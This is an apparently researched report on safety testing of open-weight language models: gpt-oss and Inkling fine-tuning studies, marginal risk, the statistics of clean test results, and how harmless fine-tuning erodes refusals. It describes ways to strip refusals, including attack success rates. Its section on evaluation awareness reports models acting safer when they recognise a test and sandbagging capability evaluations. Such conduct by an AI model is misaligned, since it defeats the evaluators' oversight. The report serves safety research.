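The hacking tests compared gpt-oss with only one outside model, o3, which nobody could download. The results therefore show that gpt-oss was below a level OpenAI had already judged acceptable in a hosted model, but not how much it added to what other open-weight models could do.

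### METR's review

OpenAI asked several outside experts to review its method, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's role was limited to suggesting additional evaluations, or ways to bring out more of the model's ability, that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR's own table counts eight as implemented, apparently because it considers one of the nine only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for bringing out more ability, but only two of the six for additional evaluations. (The model card's figure of 11 out of 22 covers all the outside reviewers.)

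OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation that it give clear criteria for rating a model High. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat some expert scores and fell short of others, so its rating depends on which of those scores count. METR was especially interested in ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. Outsiders can check the scores in OpenAI's study, but not how OpenAI got from those scores to a rating below High.

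METR also points out that OpenAI's assumptions excluded anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The company might have no bad intentions, and the people who download its model would not need its resources.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, although METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

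### Inkling's fine-tuning study

Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test like this before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported another, in July 2026. It trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through its tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

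The company describes removing the models' refusals but does not describe training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Its study is therefore stronger evidence about the abilities the models already had at release than about what an attacker with specialist data could add. The company also reports its conclusion without scores or an assumed budget for the attacker, so outsiders have less to check than in OpenAI's case.

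Even so, many developers publish less. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable evaluations. The companies may have run tests privately, but outsiders can't tell.

### What a worst-case test can miss

A developer can test only a tiny fraction of the changes that people could make to a model after release. Fine-tuning runs differ in their data, length, method and settings, and according to Casper and colleagues, testing every combination would take too much computing power. People can also merge the model with others, cut out parts of it, or train a second model to imitate it. Safety measures that withstand one kind of change can fail against another.

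Methods also improve after the test, while the weights stay available. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the techniques it had in mid-2025, but someone could retrain it years later with better ones. Casper and colleagues mention research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning made models much more capable than advertised.

Researchers who try to build safeguards that survive retraining often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best of these defences last only several hundred training steps when other people attack them. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after the model has processed a batch of examples.) A developer's report that its safeguard is hard to remove is therefore weak evidence until somebody else has tried to remove it.

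### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The effects of filtering the original training data appear to last longer than those of training a model to suppress knowledge, because further training can easily restore suppressed knowledge, while a model has to learn what was filtered out from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version with most of the text related to biological threats removed. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep some of the harmless documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the models trained on filtered data did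 no worse on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Models with existing safeguards added after their initial training had withstood less than a tenth as much.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a lot. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. Even at $10 per processor per hour, an attack would cost about $340, whereas the attacker in OpenAI's study had at least $1 million to spend. Good training data may be harder to obtain. The biology texts used in the attacks were part of a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might take even more expertise. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands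 well how the effort put into such data relates to the damage it can do.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer to a question. The models used the passage well, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, and it made the models worse at using such passages. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could also look up the answer directly, so the model might not add much.

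Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Removing toxic text, for example, has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime don't depend on precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering may be difficult where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily, as in hacking and computer defence.

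OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same cuts. This is compatible with the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, since halving some datasets leaves a model much more to learn from than removing nearly everything on a subject. Their results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how well strict filtering would work on a model that can deduce some of the missing facts.

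### Marginal risk as a reason to release

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both justified their releases partly by comparing their models with those that people could already download. They were estimating marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for estimating this for open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps:

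1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

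OpenAI's study covers some of these steps much better than others. It specifies the attacker, compares models and discusses its uncertainties. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated evaluation scores as the only factor in marginal risk, although other factors, such as ease of fine-tuning, could also matter. The study also does not estimate how well existing defences would stop an attack. Without that estimate, nobody can convert a lead of three to five points on a biology test into a change in the probability of an attack.

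Marginal risk is still worth estimating, since withholding a model prevents little misuse if people can already download an equivalent one. The estimate can also help decide how much testing a model needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive evaluation for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. It also cautions that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm could follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections.

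The answer also depends on what one compares the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model, and the world at some earlier date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

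A baseline of currently available models can change quickly. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology. This lowered the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model was no safer. Kimi K3 raised the baseline for hacking in the same way in July 2026.

### How small increases add up

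Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of some catastrophe is 1% a year, and developers agree to publish any model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the first brings the risk to 1.1%, which becomes the baseline for the second. The risk reaches 1.95% after seven releases and 10.8% after 25, even though every developer has followed the rule. If the developers had instead agreed to keep the risk at or below 2%, they would have had to stop after the seventh release.

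The problem is worse when two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can correctly say that withholding its own model would have made little difference, even though withholding both could have made a large one.

GovAI's report describes how this could erode safety standards, gradually or suddenly, if one company lowers its protections and many others follow. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds a moral objection. Its author agrees that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who is putting everybody's lives at risk. The author also thinks this reasoning discourages cooperation, when developers should be coordinating to avoid building dangerous systems at all.

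One reply is to keep the comparison but add a fixed limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers marginal risk important for keeping precautions in proportion, but argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk to avoid this gradual accumulation. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to High without any single large jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's High rating is such a limit, but the company has not published its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether they stay the same between releases.

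Better defences can also offset the increases. In the invented example, if defenders cut the risk by a tenth after each release, it rises from 1% to 1.1%, then falls to 0.99%. The *International AI Safety Report* says more generally that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. But this depends on defenders keeping up, which a developer can't establish by testing its own model.

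Supporters of open release also object to counting only the risks. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open weights reduce the danger of AI systems escaping human control because they help outside researchers work on safety and raise public awareness of what AI can do. The post concedes that they could also speed up general AI progress, which would probably be harmful. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that precautionary rules with vague standards of acceptable risk put open models at a disadvantage and discourage developers from releasing capable ones. These are good reasons to weigh benefits against risks and to make any limit clear enough for developers to follow. A limit is still needed because each release's benefits could appear to outweigh its marginal risk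 while the total risk keeps growing.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets developers gather more evidence, and gives defenders more time, before the weights are released, which cannot be undone. Thinking Machines Lab describes starting with hosted access for a limited group, then opening monitored access to the public, and eventually, perhaps, releasing the weights. Vetted defenders can use the early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and vetted safety researchers can study the model's internals.

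Before publishing the weights, a company can also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. This gives customers many of the benefits of an open-weight model, while the company keeps the control that comes with hosting it. Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in this idea because it runs such a service, called Tinker.

Developers can use these stages to learn what people actually try to do with the model, which they can only guess at in laboratory tests. The stages reveal less about patient attackers, who can wait until the weights are public. Longer stages give defenders more time, but Thinking Machines Lab warns that the stages must also move fast enough for the lessons to remain relevant, because AI is advancing so quickly.

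The company has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should make a developer stop, or how to measure whether society is ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers of access that depend on rigorous risk assessment, but finds no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. Without such standards, two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

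### Low marginal risk and a usable product

OpenAI's study concerns severe misuse by attackers. A business building on gpt-oss faces other risks, such as factual errors. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b without web access answered 16.8% of the questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If every other open-weight model made as many mistakes, gpt-oss would add no marginal risk of factual error, but it would still be a poor choice for a medical information service that had no way to look things up.

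GovAI's report points out that accidents such as harmful health advice are also likely to increase with the number of people using a model. A pharmacy chain that puts a chatbot on its website exposes its customers to errors they would not otherwise have encountered, even if the model behind it was already available to download.

Thinking Machines Lab found that Inkling added no material risk beyond what open-weight models already posed, but in the model card it tells developers to evaluate Inkling for their own use, language and users before deployment. It also advises against medical, legal and safety-critical uses without further fine-tuning, specialist validation and human oversight. These recommendations are consistent with the finding because the lab was comparing Inkling with other models that an attacker could download. A hospital that wants to replace a nurse's telephone line with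 Inkling would need to compare Inkling's advice with the nurse's.

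## Why no test set can cover a general-purpose model

A hospital that compares Inkling with its own nurses knows roughly what callers will ask, but Thinking Machines Lab could not know this when it published the weights. People can send a general-purpose model any text, and often pictures and sound, so a developer can test only a small sample of the inputs it will receive. Coverage, the share of those inputs about which the tests give evidence, can be very low even for a model that passes every test.

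### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent, so that one result does not affect the chance of another. The probability of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean result would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one that satisfies

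(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1%, after 3,000 prompts without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show this.

Airbnb's assistant alone handles nearly 100,000 conversations a day. At 100,000 a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 100 harmful answers daily. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need to run 300,000 test prompts without a failure. Lowering it to one failure a year would take about 110 million.

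A model that fails in one of every 10,000 conversations has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. At 100,000 conversations a day, it would then fail about ten times a day. If a model fails one of the tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.16%, compared with 0.1% if it passes them all.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a drug trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Thoroughness matters in testing language models too, because the scorer is usually another model. If it detects only 80% of harmful answers, 3,000 apparently clean results put the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers at 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

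The tests may not be independent either. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, assume independence but call the assumption approximate at best, since a vehicle's successive decisions can depend on one another. Test prompts can be similarly related. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests and has a program reword each one 30 times. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the 3,000 prompts amount to only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3%.

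### Aircraft and cars

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the kind of reliability people expect of aircraft controls. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

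Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Language models have some of this advantage, because a developer can run many copies at once and easily collect 300,000 answers. But Butler and Finelli also point out that testers must check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle when the output is a page of medical advice.

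Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the same death rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

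By September 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271 million driverless miles, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's first figure, but Waymo accumulated the miles by carrying passengers on public roads, so most of the evidence arrived after the decision to launch. The evidence is also much stronger for injuries than for deaths, because injuries are far more common. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

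The rule of three gives an upper limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what to expect instead. If an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing, then

probability of no failure during a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. The same formula works with conversations instead of hours. After 3,000 tests without a failure, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 conversations. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would handle that many in 43 minutes, and its chance of completing the first day without a failure is about 3%.

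*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach assumes developers know less about their own systems than they usually do. Nobody would build a self-driving car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road, so the better question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula can take such prior confidence into account, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that confidence. In one of their examples, an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if the engineer essentially believed that already. A good record with earlier products supports only a modest claim. If ten out of ten have met the standard, their formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting it, or about 92%, assuming it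 is comparable to the earlier ones. A language-model developer can cite its refusal training as a reason for confidence, but it needs separate evidence of how well that training works.

Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a developer that retrains its model after the 2,999th test cannot simply count the earlier results towards a total of 3,000 clean tests.

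According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category of software, but states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### When the test prompts differ from real use

The calculations so far assume that the tester draws prompts at random from the mixture users will send, but benchmark prompts are rarely chosen that way. A model that refused all 313 StrongREJECT questions would have a bound of about 1%, but only for questions chosen in the same way.

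Suppose that three of a developer's 3,000 prompts are about doses of medicine, and the model answers every prompt safely. A pharmacy chain then uses the model in a chatbot, where 20% of the conversations are about doses. The approximation 3/n works only for samples larger than about 30, so the bound for dose questions needs the exact formula:

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

The tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 63% on dose questions. A model with that failure rate would still have a 5% chance of answering all three correctly. In the pharmacy's chatbot, it would fail in 12.6% of all conversations (20% × 63%). At 100,000 conversations a day, that is 12,600 dangerous answers instead of the 100 implied by the overall bound.

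Both figures come from the same clean result. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of request, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the model's failure rates on them, then

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Dose questions make up 0.1% of the developer's test set but 20% of what the pharmacy's customers ask, so the same model can have a very different overall failure rate in the pharmacy. To get a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for dose questions, somebody has to test 3,000 of them. A developer who kept the original mixture would need 3 million prompts to include that many. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, so drug researchers do the same calculation when they look for side effects in one age group.

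Self-driving cars are a real example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in three cities. Waymo's rates were 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Because the figures are relative to human drivers, some of the difference may come from how people drive in each city. Even so, a prediction for San Francisco based on the Phoenix result would have been much too optimistic.

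Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. They wanted test cases that statistically represent the inputs a program will receive, and they cited industrial projects that had achieved this. But they knew of no way to use tests from one environment to calculate how reliable a program would be in another.

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from other people's machines to use as a source of test prompts. Even if it had all of those logs, a test set based on average use would not represent what most deployers' users ask, since a bank's customers ask different questions from a games company's.

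Attackers search for prompts that work rather than sampling at random. A prompt that ordinary users would type once in a billion conversations can do a lot of damage if someone finds it and posts it online.

An overall failure rate can also hide which kinds of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad studied a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. They found that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. A language model's score has the same weakness if it counts refusals of harmless questions and answers to harmful ones as the same kind of failure.

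### Counting the settings

Salako and Muhammad restrict their data to what they call an operational slice, to avoid averaging over different conditions. Their example is dry daytime city driving, at a signalled junction, at 10–15 metres per second, with one version of the software. The same conditions at a slightly different speed make another slice.

The equivalent for a language model might specify the language, the type of input, the subject, the tools that the model can use, and the numerical format of the weights. Any of these can affect how the model behaves. A modest list of options gives

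20 languages × 3 types of input × 10 subjects × 5 sets of tools × 4 formats = 12,000 combinations

Testing each combination with 3,000 prompts would take 36 million in total. A large company could afford to generate that many answers, but checking them would be harder. Having people review 1% of the answers, at a minute each, would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

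Even then, some results with no failures could be due to chance. Each bound has a 95% confidence level, so a model that failed 0.1% of the time in every combination would still pass with no failures in about 600 of the 12,000. It would take further tests to distinguish those combinations from ones where the model fails less often.

The list also leaves out system prompts, guard models, conversation length, and every change to the weights except a change of numerical format. Each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations, so twenty of them would multiply it by about a million.

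The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the principle that no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. It therefore recommends that developers state exactly what they claim. For example, a tester could check the claim that "the 16-bit version, used in English without tools, refuses requests of this kind at least 99.9% of the time," but no number of tests could support the claim that "the model is safe."

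### What a test score measures

Adding prompts to a test does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. A test's "construct validity" is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a test of refusals might mainly measure how a model reacts to alarming words.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did far better on StrongREJECT than on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts, although a reader might take either score as a measure of how well it refuses harmful requests. A company that relied on the StrongREJECT score would have overestimated how well the model refuses such requests, and asking more questions of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

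Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that researchers treat certain benchmarks as measures of general ability, although each is a limited collection of particular tasks. No such collection can represent everything people might want a system to do. The same criticism applies to safety benchmarks, which cover only the harms their designers thought of and chose to include. OpenAI's checks did not stop the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, even though flattery is easy to recognise once somebody looks for it.

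Many benchmark studies also leave out basic statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point difference between models is real or due to chance.

Another study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can barely distinguish them, although it can still be a valid test. Newer benchmarks were only somewhat better, with a saturation rate of 42.9% for those less than two years old, compared with 54.5% for those more than five years old.

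### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes leading models with this ability, and warns more generally that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what happens in use.

When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaved as its developer intended.

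A model that recognises it is being tested can look safer than it is in both main kinds of evaluation. In a safeguard evaluation, it may refuse more carefully than it would with an ordinary user. In a capability evaluation, it may deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging.

The effect on the rule-of-three bound depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose it recognises 60% of the prompts and always behaves well on those. Only the other 1,200 of the 3,000 prompts test its ordinary behaviour, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. If it recognises them all, the test gives no bound, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not produce one. A tester also doesn't know what share of the prompts the model recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

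Testers can respond by making their prompts more like ordinary use, for instance by adapting real conversations. With an open-weight model, outside researchers can also look in the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test. These methods can reduce the problem, but a tester who finds no such signs may have missed them. Evaluation awareness matters less for some tests, because a model that cannot solve a problem will fail whether or not it detects the test.

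### Testing fewer combinations

Test results across the 12,000 combinations are correlated, because the same weights produce the behaviour in all of them. If a model reliably refuses to explain how to build a bomb in English, French and Japanese, it will probably refuse in German too. Counting each combination separately ignores this correlation.

Testers can use this to run far fewer tests. In the example above, 200 well-chosen combinations are enough to cover every pair of options, such as every language with every subject and every tool set with every numerical format. At 3,000 prompts each, that makes 600,000 prompts instead of 36 million. These tests have a chance of finding any failure that depends on only one or two options.

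Tests can easily miss a failure that occurs only when three or more conditions combine. For example, a model might approve an improper refund only when the customer speaks Korean, the topic is insurance and the model has access to a payment tool. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software failures typically result from specific combinations of events that nobody would think of in advance. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice its normal traffic learns something about all lighter loads, but software has no comparable scale of stress.

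Testers also have to measure the correlation. They can test a random selection of the remaining combinations and see how well the first 200 predicted the results. If the predictions are accurate, testers have reason to trust them for similar settings, but much less reason to trust them for a language or tool unlike any they tried.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test usually records only whether an answer was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on a given attempt. A prompt that seems safe may still produce that behaviour once in 10,000 attempts. Most of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers try to predict how high those probabilities will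 go as the number of prompts grows.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The researchers found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants c and k from the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test, then use the formula for a larger n. Suppose, with invented figures, that Q is one in a million for 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts. Written as a power of ten, Q has gone from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, Q will be about one in 460 for 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for 100,000. A tester who sampled each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

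Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each to compare their forecasts with the results. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

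For most of these forecasts, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted, 75% of the time, whether the most effective prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

This is much better than the rule of three, which treats all clean results alike. A developer can learn that danger is rising steeply before it observes any failures. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 100 failures a day is compatible with anything from 10 to 1,000. The largest deployment in the study was at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the researchers did not check forecasts for millions or billions of prompts.

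Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, which is the greater limitation for open-weight models. They did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. Their method could help the pharmacy chain forecast rare failures from a sample of its own customers' questions, but the developer's test set contains only three dose questions, too few to extrapolate from.

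Other researchers try to produce rare failures directly to study them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of a chosen behaviour, such as profanity or an unexpected switch of language. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model, keeps the outputs that show the behaviour, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. The baseline first needs some genuine examples, and if a behaviour appears once in a million outputs, the tester would have to generate about a million outputs to find each one. The tester must also know which behaviour to look for.

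### Harms beyond a model's ability

A single result can sometimes cover all 12,000 combinations. If a model lacks the knowledge needed to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, it cannot do so in any language, for any deployer or in response to any jailbreak. A developer can therefore rule out some severe harms without predicting how people will use the model, which is the reasoning behind worst-case fine-tuning tests.

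The argument is only as reliable as the estimate of the model's maximum ability, and weak elicitation makes that estimate too low. Outside help can also raise the maximum, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant passages. A maximum measured without a search tool may be too low for the same model with one.

A developer also cannot rule out harms that require little skill by showing that a model has limited capabilities. Any model capable of running a pharmacy's chatbot can state the wrong dose, reveal one customer's details to another or encourage somebody to stop taking a medicine. How often these harms happen depends on what the pharmacy's customers ask and how the pharmacy has set up the model.

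## How fine-tuning and other changes invalidate earlier results

Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its model on 10,000 old customer conversations so the chatbot knows the products and sounds more like the staff. The developer's 3,000 clean results put an upper bound of 0.1% on the original weights' failure rate for similar prompts. Nobody has tested the pharmacy's new weights, so it has no bound on their failure rate.

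The old result would still be useful if the pharmacy had good reason to think that the training had not changed the tested behaviour. The absence of harmful content in the training conversations is weak evidence of this.

### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning a finished model weakened its refusals even when the datasets were harmless and commonly used, though harmful data weakened them more.

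Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little training this can take. They gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, on either 256 examples or about 10,000, until the copies complied with none of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then fine-tuned each copy on 100 examples from Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. They went through the examples five times in batches of 20, adjusting the weights 25 times in total.

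They also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses less computing power. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers to adjust them. The table shows attack success rates.

| Llama 3.1 8B version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Meta released it | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
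| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The version with 256 safety examples did better than Meta's before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, so the parent models' scores did not predict which derivative would be safer. Guo and colleagues repeated the full fine-tuning with Qwen2.5 7B and with a second harmless dataset, and every combination ended between 59.6% and 85.7%.

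Models published for real use show more mixed effects. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Overall, medical training brought no significant safety benefit.

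Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make audio models less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on ordinary questions and answers raised Kimi-Audio's attack success rate by 53 percentage points on one benchmark. Its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 5 points, so a company that checked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the safety problem.

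### Why refusals are so fragile

Guo and colleagues think that a model detects a harmful request in its earlier layers and produces the refusal in its last ones. Harmless fine-tuning leaves the detection mostly intact but disturbs the final step. To test this, they ran the same harmful prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning, and copied the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the original tendency to refuse rather than comply, measured at the first word of the answer.

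The refusals were also easy to restore. Making the version with about 10,000 safety examples begin its answers with "I'm sorry" cut its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. For the version with 256, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0%. A downstream developer can therefore repair this damage with little effort, but has to run a test first to detect it.

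In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's weights changed throughout training. They trained a copy of the model on harmful answers to see which way its weights moved, then checked whether training on harmless examples moved them the same way. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, its weights drifted steadily in the harmful direction. Its score on an automated safety scale fell from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, then to below 1 as the drift slowed. A company that tested the model after a short trial run could have got a reassuring result shortly before the larger drop.

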